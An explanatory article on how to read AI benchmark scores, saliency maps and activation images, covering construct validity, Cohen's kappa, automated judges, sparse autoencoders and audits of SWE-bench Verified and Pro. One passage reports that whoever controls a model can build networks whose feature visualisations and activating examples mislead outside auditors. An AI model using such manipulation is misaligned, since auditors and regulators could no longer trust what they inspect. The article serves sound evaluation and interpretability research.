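# Reading AI benchmark scores, saliency maps and activation images: why trained interpretation is still needed

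## What benchmark scores, saliency maps and activation images are

Developers and outside testers get much of what they know about an AI system from outputs that other software computes. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and people use the resulting scores to compare AI models. A saliency map is a heat map over a single input, such as a photograph or a sentence, that estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the model's output. An activation image is a picture of what makes one small component inside the model respond. Researchers disagree about how much training it takes to interpret these outputs.

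Software produces benchmark scores, saliency maps and activation images, but only after people have made a series of decisions. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues point out that people define the tasks, test data and metric of an automated benchmark before the test runs without them.

### A chest X-ray classifier

Suppose a company offers a hospital a program that takes in chest X-rays and reports whether the patient has pneumonia. The brochure gives an accuracy of 92%. It also shows an X-ray with a red patch over the lower right lung, next to a grey, cloudy picture captioned "Unit 212: fluid in the lung".

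The company got the 92% accuracy figure by running the program on 1,000 X-rays that already had labels, 100 of them labelled as pneumonia. The program flagged 60 of those 100 and cleared 860 of the other 900, which makes 920 correct answers. This doesn't guarantee that it will be right about 92 of the next 100 patients. A program that never reported pneumonia would have scored 90% on the same X-rays.

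Two other figures separate the kinds of error. Sensitivity is the share of sick patients whom the program flags (here 60%), and specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it clears (about 96%). Both depend on a threshold, because the program outputs a number between 0 and 1 and someone has to decide how high it must be to count as "pneumonia". With a lower threshold, the same program might flag 85 of the 100 sick patients and clear 810 of the 900 healthy ones. Accuracy would drop to 89.5%, but a hospital that fears missed cases would still prefer the lower threshold. *PulmoSight-XAI* (2026), which describes a chest X-ray classifier with 14 labels, chooses each label's threshold by trying values from 0.1 to 0.9 and keeping the one with the highest average of sensitivity and specificity. In this example, that rule would pick the lower threshold, because its average is 87.5%, compared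 with 77.8% for the original.

A benchmark score also depends on who chose the gold labels, the answers that count as correct. For X-rays, people assign these labels, and they differ. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) gives label counts for a set of about 650 chest X-rays. One annotator marked an enlarged heart on 23.5% of the images and another on 3.2%. The first marked collapsed lung tissue on 6.8% and the second on 25.4%. A program that never reported an enlarged heart would therefore be 76.5% accurate by the first annotator's labels and 96.8% accurate by the second's.

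### Inside the network

The heat map and the cloudy picture both depend on the program's internal workings. The program is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic that turns an input (the brightness of each pixel) into an output (the number for pneumonia). The arithmetic runs in layers, and each layer passes its results to the next. The output also depends on numbers inside the network called weights, which nobody sets by hand. A training procedure adjusts them over many labelled examples until the outputs come close to the labels. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, their survey of research on model internals, that people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

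A unit, or neuron, is one small calculator within a layer. It multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds the products and applies a simple function to the sum, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. An activation is the number a unit produces for a given input. Unit 212 might produce 0 for one patient's X-ray and 7.3 for another's.

A feature is a direction in a model's activations that researchers take to stand for one concept. If a layer had only two units, you could plot their activations as a point on a sheet of paper, and a feature would be an arrow on that sheet. If the arrow for "fluid" is (0.6, 0.8) and the two units' activations are 3 and 1, the strength of the feature is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. The same calculation works for real layers, which can have thousands of units.

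Researchers turned to directions because single units were hard to name. Barez and colleagues report that one unit often responds strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to people. Unit 212, for example, might respond to both fluid and the edge of a shoulder blade. A leading explanation, still a hypothesis, is that networks store more features than they have units, so features share units. Barez and colleagues also set a stricter condition than "stand for" suggests: a feature's activation should predict the concept, and strengthening or suppressing the feature should change the model's behaviour accordingly. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists work in which "feature" variously means a single neuron, a direction, an element of a learned dictionary or a node in a larger circuit.

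### The heat map and the picture

To a doctor, the red patch appears to mark where the program found pneumonia. Grad-CAM is a common way to make such a map, and *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, outlines how it works. The method works backwards from the pneumonia output to a late layer of the network and estimates how strongly each region of the image contributed to that output. The result is a coarse grid, which software lays over the X-ray in colour. Someone chose the method, the colour scale, and how to resize and standardise the X-ray beforehand. Resizing and standardising the X-ray differently can change what the map highlights.

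Even a good saliency map shows only a location. A red patch over the lower right lung could mean that the program responded to cloudy tissue there or to a monitoring wire lying across it.

The cloudy picture is a feature visualisation, an image generated by software rather than an X-ray of a patient. The software starts from random noise and repeatedly alters the pixels to make unit 212 respond more strongly. Without constraints, this process tends to produce something like static, so its designers add constraints that favour smooth, natural-looking images. Some of what a viewer recognises may come from those constraints. The company also chose which unit to print, out of thousands, and a person wrote the caption. Another way to portray the unit is to collect its activating examples, the real X-rays on which it responds most. If the shoulder blades turned up in those examples, the caption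 would be in doubt.

### Validity and reliability

Psychologists had a similar difficulty with tests of intelligence and personality, because nobody can observe intellect or anxiety directly and compare it with the score. Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what test makers should investigate before publishing a test. Its main innovation was the term construct validity, which is the degree to which a score measures the ability or property it is named after. Two committee members, Cronbach and Meehl, explained the idea at length in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), which defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance".

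Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough if the tester uses the scores only to predict sweating. Claiming that the test measures proneness to anxiety takes other kinds of evidence, because it might measure academic ambition instead. The tester could check, for example, whether high scorers seem tense to their friends and whether scores are unrelated to career plans. Validity is therefore a property of how the scores are interpreted. As Cronbach and Meehl write, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Similarly, the brochure's 92% may be a valid measure of agreement with one set of labels but a poor measure of the ability to detect pneumonia.

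How serious this is depends on the name. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) treats construct validity as key for benchmarks of abstract abilities such as "reasoning", for which no outside standard exists. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, describe a hiring program that predicts how long people stay in a job. Even if the forecasts are accurate, an employer who reads a low one as a lack of diligence goes beyond the evidence, because staying also depends on working conditions and other offers. Their favourable example is diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, because doctors have defined the condition and it leaves visible signs. Pneumonia on an X-ray is much more like diabetic eye disease than like diligence, though the trouble over labels shows that it is not quite as favourable a case.

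Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated. *SPHERE* (2025), a checklist for evaluating AI systems that people work with, divides it into stability over time, agreement between versions of a test, and consistency among a test's parts. Stability over time can be easy to achieve with software. If the hospital reruns the program on the same 1,000 images with the same settings, it will normally get 92% again.

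Now suppose that most of the pneumonia X-rays came from a portable machine used for the sickest patients, and that the program learned to respond to the look of portable images. It still scores 92% on every run, and it would score about the same on new X-rays from the same wards, because the machine and the disease go together there too. The score is reliable, but it is not a valid measure of how well the program detects pneumonia.

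Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, place reliability and validity on one scale. They define reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between methods as different as possible. They reprint data from 1934 in which schoolchildren rated one another on courtesy, honesty, poise and drive. The ratings were reliable, with coefficients from 0.74 to 0.89, but they correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16 with word-association test scores for the same traits. The test's unreliability lowers these correlations, but the standard correction raises them only to between about 0.2 and 0.3. The courtesy and honesty ratings correlated with each other at 0.74, which suggests that the children were mostly recording a general impression of their classmates.

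Validity is also hard to reduce to a single number. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test of creativity that correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, which by definition has nothing to do with creativity, and at 0.60 with a laboratory task that has something to do with it. By squaring the correlations, they classify 16% of the reliable variation in scores as irrelevant and, tentatively, at least 36% as relevant. The relevant share is therefore between 36% and 84%, and only other kinds of studies would narrow that range.

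### Agreement between two graders: Cohen's kappa

For reliability there are formulas. A common one applies when two people sort the same items into categories, as when graders mark a chatbot's answers or radiologists label X-rays. The percentage of items on which they agree flatters them, because two people who mostly give the same verdict will often coincide by luck. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, subtracts the luck:

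kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two graders mark 100 answers and each passes 90.

| | Grader B passes | Grader B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A passes | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| Grader A fails | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The two graders agree on 82 passes and 2 fails, so observed agreement is 0.84. If each had passed 90 answers at random, both would pass an answer with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both would fail it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Chance agreement is therefore 0.82, and kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.02 / 0.18, or about 0.11. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Kappa is so low here because, as the table shows, at least one grader failed 18 of the answers but both failed only 2 of those.

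*Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a textbook section by the statistician Bland, gives an extreme case. One observer answers "no" to 80 of 100 items and a second answers "no" to all of them. They agree 80% of the time, but kappa is zero.

Kappa depends on how common each verdict is. If our graders had each passed 50 answers and still agreed on 84, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa 0.68. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, found the same effect in real ratings. Two veterinary examiners judged the left eyes of 60 dogs fit or unfit for breeding and agreed on 53, or 88%, but nearly every verdict was "fit" and kappa was only 0.18. When the researchers rearranged the data so that the two verdicts were about equally common, with the same 53 agreements, kappa rose to 0.77. A low kappa may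 therefore reflect careless graders or just a rare category, and a reader needs the whole table to tell which. Other agreement statistics try to reduce this problem. A high kappa is evidence of reliability, not accuracy, because two radiologists who learned the same mistake from the same teacher will still agree with each other.

### Two kinds of expertise

A trained reader is someone who knows the subject under test, how the output was made, or both. A radiologist, for example, can judge whether the labels match what doctors mean by pneumonia, whether a miss does more harm than a false alarm, and whether the red patch lies where disease would show. Knowing how the output was made includes knowing what threshold was used, how the test images were chosen, what Grad-CAM computes, and how much of the cloudy picture comes from the smoothing.

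The radiologists' review similarly distinguishes plausible explanations, which fit what a clinician expects, from faithful ones, which match what the model actually computes. A clinician can judge plausibility by looking at a map, but judging faithfulness requires a comparison with the model itself, because a plausible but unfaithful map looks exactly like one that is both. Subject knowledge can even mislead. When two heat-map methods disagree about the same X-ray, the review warns against trusting whichever map fits clinical intuition, since a doctor who does that is checking the program only against the doctor's own opinion.

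## Three views on whether these outputs need a trained reader

The hospital could respond to the brochure in three ways. It could ask for a better test, with more X-rays and more careful labels, and then rely on the score. It could hire someone who understands both chest X-rays and neural networks to review the test set and the settings. Or it could treat the red patch on the saliency map and the cloudy activation image as guesses about how the program works, and pay for experiments that might prove them wrong.

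Researchers who evaluate AI models or study their internal workings lean towards the same three views, labelled here the measurement view, the trained-reader view and the testing view. These labels summarise a scattered literature, and many researchers hold parts of several views. Some of the best arguments for one view come from people who accept much of another.

### The measurement view

On this view, an automated measure needs little expert reading once people have checked it properly against human judgement. One argument is that networks with tens of billions of parameters are too large for people to inspect by hand. *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, published by OpenAI in 2023, addresses this problem. OpenAI used its model GPT-4 to write a short description of each of the 307,200 neurons in the older GPT-2, and then to score the descriptions. Most scored poorly,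 and people wrote better ones, but OpenAI expected the descriptions to improve as models did.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues applied the idea to sparse autoencoders in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features out of a very large number, sometimes millions. They put the cost of labelling a million features at $200, and their labels scored about as well as a person's. At five minutes per feature, one person would need about 40 years of full-time work to label that many. By their figures, having a language model test the labels costs more, roughly $6,000 per million, but still far less than 40 years of salary.

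Cost also matters in grading. A computer can mark a multiple-choice test by matching answers, but a long answer about a biology experiment needs a grader who understands it. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, calls expert graders the gold standard but also a bottleneck. It compares five ways of setting up an automated judge, a language model that grades another model's output. The simplest, which used a single scoring guide, did best. In several cases it was at least as accurate as non-experts, at less than a thousandth of the cost. The non-experts were a small pilot group, and the report still advises developers to check a judge against specialists before using it.

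Experts also often disagree with one another. For *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five experts compared each of ten pairs of AI-written research reports. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 58% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. An automated judge agreed with individual experts more often, 68% of the time. The low agreement among experts is clearer than this difference, which is uncertain because the 68% estimate comes from only 50 human judgements and has a confidence interval of 54% to 80%.

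Automated judges make errors too, but people can measure consistent errors and subtract them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a correction that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests. It needs the judge's sensitivity (here, the share of correct answers that it accepts) and its specificity (the share of incorrect answers that it rejects):

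true share correct = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones. A chatbot that is right 60% of the time will score 66%, because out of every 100 answers the judge accepts 54 of the 60 correct ones and 12 of the 40 incorrect ones. The formula recovers the chatbot's true accuracy: (0.66 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.36 / 0.60 = 0.60. A chatbot that is right 90% of the time will score 84%. Without the correction, the 30-point difference between the two chatbots would look like 18 points.

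People still have to grade a sample of answers themselves to find the two error rates. The more accurate the judge is, the more work it saves them. Suppose people grade 200 of the first chatbot's answers and the judge grades an unlimited number. Under the variance formula from Lee, Zeng and colleagues, the corrected score has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points at 95% confidence. The 200 human grades alone would give a margin of about 7 points, so this judge doesn't help. A judge that is right 95% of the time on both kinds of answer would cut the margin to about 3 points. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) also measures the judge's bias on a small set of human labels and corrects for it, but uses a different estimator.

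The history of image benchmarks also offers some support. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, by the computer scientist Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes an experiment with ImageNot, a noisy collection of web images that researchers built to differ from the standard ImageNet collection in everything but size. The researchers trained the main image classifiers of the ImageNet era on ImageNot from scratch, and the models ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet. Accuracy figures do not carry over like this. Someone choosing between two programs may therefore need less help with a benchmark than someone who, like the hospital, wants to know how often a program will be right.

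### The trained-reader view

A score or picture depends on choices that do not appear in it. People who hold the trained-reader view argue that only someone who knows those choices and the subject can tell a real result from an artefact. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* makes this case for benchmark scores. Epoch AI, which runs benchmarks independently of the developers, reports that decisions at every stage, beginning with the wording of the instructions, can change the result. Bugs can also enter at every stage. Two published scores for the same benchmark may therefore not be comparable, and a reader cannot tell this from the scores alone.

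The problem is at least as bad for feature labels. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) had one language model label features and another score the labels. Researchers use these scores to compare sparse autoencoder designs. The study varied the text collection, the random draw of example passages, the model that wrote the labels and the labels' phrasing. For one common score, on the smaller of two models, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variation and the autoencoder's design for less than 7%. Average scores looked stable, but on most of the scores the ten best features from one draw had no reliable overlap with the ten best from another, so someone who picked features to study from a single list would mostly be picking by luck.

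This is strong evidence that such a score means little without its settings. It is weaker evidence that the score needs a trained reader, because van der Ben and colleagues did not test whether experts would have done better. They recommend a checklist of settings to report and a stability check, which is itself a calculation.

Other artefacts become apparent when someone reads the examples. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a feature that responds at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" gets a high automatic score, even though it also covers every other use of the word. The score depends mainly on whether a label covers the cases where the feature responds, and it drops very little when the label also covers cases where the feature is silent. Anyone who read the activating examples would notice the "don't" and the "can't". A supporter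 of the measurement view could reply that the remedy is a better score, and the same paper explores a kind of explanation that takes less compute and whose false alarms are easier to count. But someone had to notice the fault before anyone could fix the score.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, object to having one language model write the labels and another score them, with no correct answer to compare either with. A low score might mean that the feature itself is unclear, in which case researchers should retrain the autoencoder, or that a clear feature has a bad label, in which case they should rewrite the label. Kim and colleagues conclude that human oversight "remains essential". They concede that nobody can inspect the 16,384 to 262,144 features of a typical autoencoder by hand, so their software directs experts to the features most worth reading and extends the experts' judgments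 to the rest.

In *Automating interpretability with agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne report that 38% of the labels from Delphi, the software that Paulo and colleagues released, fail in some way. For example, some are false or hard to read, and others misidentify features that mainly affect what the model writes next. Parkhamchuk and Payne built an AI agent that ran experiments and revised its own labels, but its labels scored no higher than Delphi's. They could not tell whether the agent was no better or the scores failed to reflect an improvement, so they asked human specialists to write labels for comparison.

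The reader needs relevant knowledge. In *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), workers hired through an online marketplace judged descriptions of neurons. The researchers could estimate and allow for the workers' error rates, but could not give the workers knowledge they lacked. They warn that a crowd may favour simple descriptions over accurate ones that take specialist knowledge to recognise. In the brochure's case, a crowd might prefer "cloudy area" to the name of a particular lung disease.

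### The testing view

Supporters of the testing view agree that the outputs are easy to misread, but doubt that training solves the problem. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020), written at Facebook AI Research, is the fullest statement of this view. It opens with the example of a bell curve. In hundreds of dimensions, nearly all of the curve's mass lies in a thin shell at some distance from the centre. People naturally expect otherwise, because in one dimension most of the mass lies near the middle, and in two dimensions the curve looks like a smooth hill. Neural networks have very many dimensions, and even people with mathematical training cannot picture them.

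Images add to the danger because a striking one makes people feel they understand, whether or not it is accurate. Leavitt and Morcos compare inspecting visualisations to taking a Rorschach test, in which people read their own ideas into an inkblot. Experts also choose which examples to examine and print, and can pick flattering ones without meaning to. Saliency maps are the leading cautionary example. Many methods produced almost the same maps after researchers replaced the model's weights with random numbers. Those maps tended to trace the outlines of objects, which people find meaningful anyway. Leavitt and Morcos advise researchers to be more sceptical the more intuitive a result feels.

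They propose instead turning every interpretation into a falsifiable hypothesis, a claim that some possible result would prove wrong, and they show how to strengthen one in steps. "Neurons that respond to specific features are the foundation of the network" is too vague to test. "If such neurons matter, we should find some" is testable, but finding them would prove little. A better version is that accuracy will fall when researchers switch those neurons off. The strongest version is that switching off neurons that respond to curves should reduce accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective each neuron is. It also includes a rival explanation, that the network relies on directions spread across many neurons, and predicts that removing those directions would reduce accuracy more.

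The caption "Unit 212: fluid in the lung" would need the same test. If it is right, switching off unit 212 should make the program miss fluid in more X-rays and leave its performance on the others largely unchanged. If the program instead gets worse on X-rays with a prominent shoulder blade, the caption is wrong, however convincing the picture looked to the radiologist.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) reach a similar conclusion about feature visualisation in *Don't trust your eyes*. They built networks whose visualisations were unrelated to how their units responded to ordinary photographs. They recommend using the method to explore a network but not to confirm a claim about it, and always alongside other evidence, such as activating examples. Even that combination can fail, because someone who controls the model can manipulate the activating examples too. They therefore advise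 outside auditors, such as regulators, not to rely on feature visualisation for a model that someone else trained. The hospital is in the same position when it reads the brochure.

Leavitt and Morcos still call intuition essential as a starting point, and Geirhos and colleagues still call feature visualisations useful. The weak point of the testing view is that tests also need interpretation. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, restate the demand for falsifiable claims and add that findings should be reproducible and should predict new behaviour. They find that many current experiments don't meet that standard. Changing one feature often alters several behaviours at once, or works on one input and fails on a similar one. In their example, a translation model learns from text in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron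 that responds to "doctor" and a neuron that responds to "male" would behave identically on such text, so switching either off would have the same effect. Researchers could tell the two apart using sentences about women doctors and men in other jobs, but someone would have to think of writing those sentences.

### Researchers who combine the views

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) draws on all three views. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, writes that older tools produce "complex objects that trained researchers need to carefully interpret". Its new method produces ordinary text instead. One copy of the model turns an activation into a written explanation, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the explanation alone. Training uses an automated score that rewards explanations allowing a close reconstruction.

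That score does not guarantee that an explanation is true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind the announcement, reports that some explanations mentioned details absent from the original text. The researchers therefore read them for recurring themes and look for independent evidence. For example, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the explanations suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. In the training data, the researchers found foreign-language prompts that had been translated into English but were still paired with answers in the original languages. In another case, the explanations suggested that the model had planned to end a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit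 with a mouse in the explanation, converted the edited text back into an activation and added the difference to the model's own activation. The rhyme changed as predicted about half the time. This is good evidence that the explanation captured something the model used, but the failures suggest that it missed part of the plan.

Hardt is equally hard to assign to one view. He defends benchmark rankings, and he also co-wrote the 2018 study that tested saliency maps by scrambling models' weights. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

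### The questions that divide them

Much of the disagreement comes down to five questions of fact, and the answers may differ between scores, maps and images.

**Are the scores valid?** Lee, Zeng and colleagues use a correction that recovers the share of answers people would accept. If those people were grading the wrong thing, the corrected score will measure the wrong thing more precisely. The measurement view therefore depends on benchmarks that test what their names suggest, or at least on experts who can establish once and for all which ones do.

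**Do automated judges match experts?** The RAND judge matched non-experts, which is a lower bar than matching experts. A judge may also do well on one kind of answer and badly on another. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, reports that its judge passed a statistical test for replacing a human grader on human-written solutions but failed it on solutions written by language models. Error rates measured on the human-written solutions would therefore be wrong for correcting scores on the model-written ones.

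A trained reader can learn about a model from a saliency map or feature visualisation only if the image reflects what the model computes. Skill can't recover information the image doesn't contain, so unfaithful images would support the testing view more than the other two.

People who hold the trained-reader view assume that readers who know the subject and the method make fewer mistakes. Leavitt and Morcos warn that inspecting images can instead reinforce a researcher's existing biases. Only experiments that compare readers' answers with known facts about a model can show whether training makes readers more accurate, and Leavitt and Morcos complain that many developers of these methods never run experiments on people.

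**Is disagreement between experts a form of error?** Lee, Zeng and colleagues assume, in a footnote, that human graders do not disagree or that a fixed procedure has already settled their disagreements. That assumption is reasonable for arithmetic but less so for law, where the gap between the *BenGER* reviewers' highest and lowest marks for a single solution averaged 23.9 points. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three Thai bar examiners and 26 automated judges graded the same 15 answers. They agreed where the marking rules specified what to look for. Where the rules left examiners to judge the quality of the reasoning, the three split two to one between coherent readings, and the automated judges overwhelmingly followed the majority. A developer who chooses the automated judge that agrees best with such a panel will build the majority's reading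 into every later score.

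## Does a benchmark score measure what its name says?

Suppose a developer announces that its new model scores 70% on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known test of software engineering. Software engineering covers many kinds of work, from designing systems to reviewing colleagues' code. The benchmark's makers chose one kind, fixing reported problems in existing code, and collected 500 such problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Whoever runs the benchmark then writes a prompt (the instructions the model receives) and chooses a scaffold (the software that lets the model open files and run commands). A scoring rule marks each attempt as a pass or a failure, and the score is the share of tasks passed.

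The 70% score therefore means that, with one prompt and one scaffold, the model's changes satisfied the scoring rule on 350 of these 500 problems. Concluding that the model can do 70% of a programmer's job would require much more evidence, starting with evidence that the 500 problems resemble the job.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* examined how often benchmark makers supply such evidence. Its researchers started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model cut those to 522. A team of 29 experts read the 522 and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each of these, an expert answered questions about the ability tested, the tasks, the scoring and the authors' claims.

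About 78% of the papers defined the ability they meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness", which has no agreed meaning. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

One of the review's examples shows how choosing tasks for convenience can distort a score. Several benchmarks reuse questions from school mathematics exams such as the AIME, which students sit without a calculator, so the examiners choose numbers that are easy to handle on paper. A model's score on those questions doesn't predict how it will do with larger numbers, which language models struggle with. The review also found that 21% of benchmarks require answers in a fixed format, and a model can lose the mark for a correct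 answer if the format is wrong.

The eight recommendations for benchmark makers follow from these findings. They include defining the tested ability precisely, stating what has been left out, testing unrelated skills such as formatting separately, and choosing tasks that represent the whole range of that ability. Makers who reuse an older dataset should report its known weaknesses and compare results on the old and new versions.

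The experts did not always agree. Two of them independently reviewed each of 46 papers, and their average agreement was 0.52 on a variant of Cohen's kappa that assumes guessing raters would use every category equally often. Figures like 47.8% are therefore rough, because deciding whether a definition is contested takes judgement. Disagreement should affect the 16% less, since a reader can easily see whether a paper reports an error estimate. The review also counts only what papers report, and a benchmark may be valid even if its makers offered no evidence.

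### How hidden tests grade a code change

SWE-bench, first released in 2023, looks strong by most of these standards because its tasks come from real projects and its scoring doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Each task is based on a problem report (an "issue") posted on the code-sharing site GitHub and the set of changes a programmer submitted to resolve it (a "pull request"). These changes usually include tests, which are short programs that run the changed code and check the results.

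OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains how the grading works. The model receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, but never sees the tests. The grading software then runs two groups of tests on the changed code. Tests in the first group failed before the original fix and passed after it, so they check whether the problem is gone. Tests in the second group passed both before and after, so they check that the model hasn't broken anything else. The changed code has to pass every test in both groups.

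Programmers wrote each of these tests to check one particular fix. In a task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a user reported that a setting called "copy" had no effect. The project's developers decided to retire the setting. A model that made the setting work would therefore fail the hidden test, which checks for a warning in the exact words the developers settled on in a discussion the model cannot see.

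OpenAI tried to remove such tasks with the help of 93 Python developers, who first had to pass a trial based on 50 tasks that its own engineers had labelled. Three developers separately rated each of 1,699 tasks from 0 to 3 for how vague the issue was and how unfair the tests were. OpenAI chose to use the most severe of the three ratings, so a single 2 or 3 was enough to discard a task. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests, and OpenAI discarded 68.3% in total. Of the roughly 540 that remained, 500 became SWE-bench Verified.

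OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one, partly because the new one has a larger share of easy tasks. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as we would expect if the developers had removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

By February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

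The tests were too narrow in 35.5% of the audited tasks. One such task comes from pylint, a tool for checking Python code. The issue is a request for diagrams that show each variable's data type. The hidden tests try to load a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue doesn't mention, so a model that solves the problem with a function by another name fails before the tests check anything.

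In another 18.8% of the tasks, the tests were too wide. One task, from the mathematics library SymPy, describes a function that misses zero as a solution of an equation. The original pull request fixed this problem and two others, and the hidden tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described problem but failed the tests for the other two, which were not in the task description. The remaining 5.1% of the tasks had other faults.

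OpenAI audited the tasks where faults were most likely, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of all 500. If no model could pass them without inside knowledge, the highest score possible without it would be about 84%, barely above the best score at the time. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives an earlier estimate that 5% to 10% of the tasks are faulty.

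Each of the 82 tasks had also passed review by three trained developers, any one of whom could have had it removed. The later auditors had more readers per task and could use a record of 64 attempts to decide where to look. Their success is good evidence that expert reading is useful, but the earlier misses show how much experts overlook when they have only the task to read.

### Contamination

OpenAI's other worry was contamination, the presence of test problems or answers in a model's training data. The tasks and their solutions are public, and developers train models on public code. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks, from the web framework Django, require a setting called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the setting was introduced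 around version 4.1.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. For some tasks, each of the three could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem's exact wording. In one case, Gemini needed only the task's ID. GPT-5 had access to the answers, so OpenAI used another model to check that it had not revealed too much.

Models' recall of some tasks makes the narrow tests a bigger problem, because a model that remembers the name `get_annotation` will pass, while one that understands the problem but doesn't know the name will fail. This recall doesn't show how many points of a score come from memory. OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

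### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro has longer tasks, 731 of which are public. The best models' pass rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark in July 2026, five months after making it.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Two reviews of the flagged tasks then ran in parallel. In one, AI agents examined each task several times. The agents could run the tests and study the surrounding code, which helped them distinguish vague instructions from ones a programmer could clarify by looking at nearby files. A researcher read their summaries, made the final decision and found 200 tasks broken. In the other review, five engineers judged each task and found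 249 broken. The engineers formed their own view first but could then consult the software's analysis, so the two reviews were not fully independent.

OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The two reviews differed most over tests that check too little and let an incomplete fix pass. The engineers chose this as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents and the researcher. Such faults are hard to find by studying failures because they show up as passes. Nobody described a similar review of the tasks the filter had cleared, so the true share of broken tasks may be higher.

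A score of 80.3% on 731 tasks means 587 passes and 144 failures. If 30% of the tasks are broken, that is about 219 tasks. Even if all 144 failures were on broken tasks, at least 75 of the passes would be on broken tasks too.

| Where the 144 failures fall | Passes on 219 broken tasks | Passes on 512 sound tasks | Pass rate on sound tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on broken tasks | 75 | 512 | 100% |
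| Evenly across both kinds | 176 | 411 | 80% |
| All on sound tasks | 219 | 368 | 72% |

The model's pass rate on sound tasks could therefore be anywhere from 72% to 100%. With the engineers' count of 249 broken tasks, the lower end falls to 70%. The benchmark score is too low where narrow tests fail good solutions, and too high where tests check too little or the model remembers the solution.

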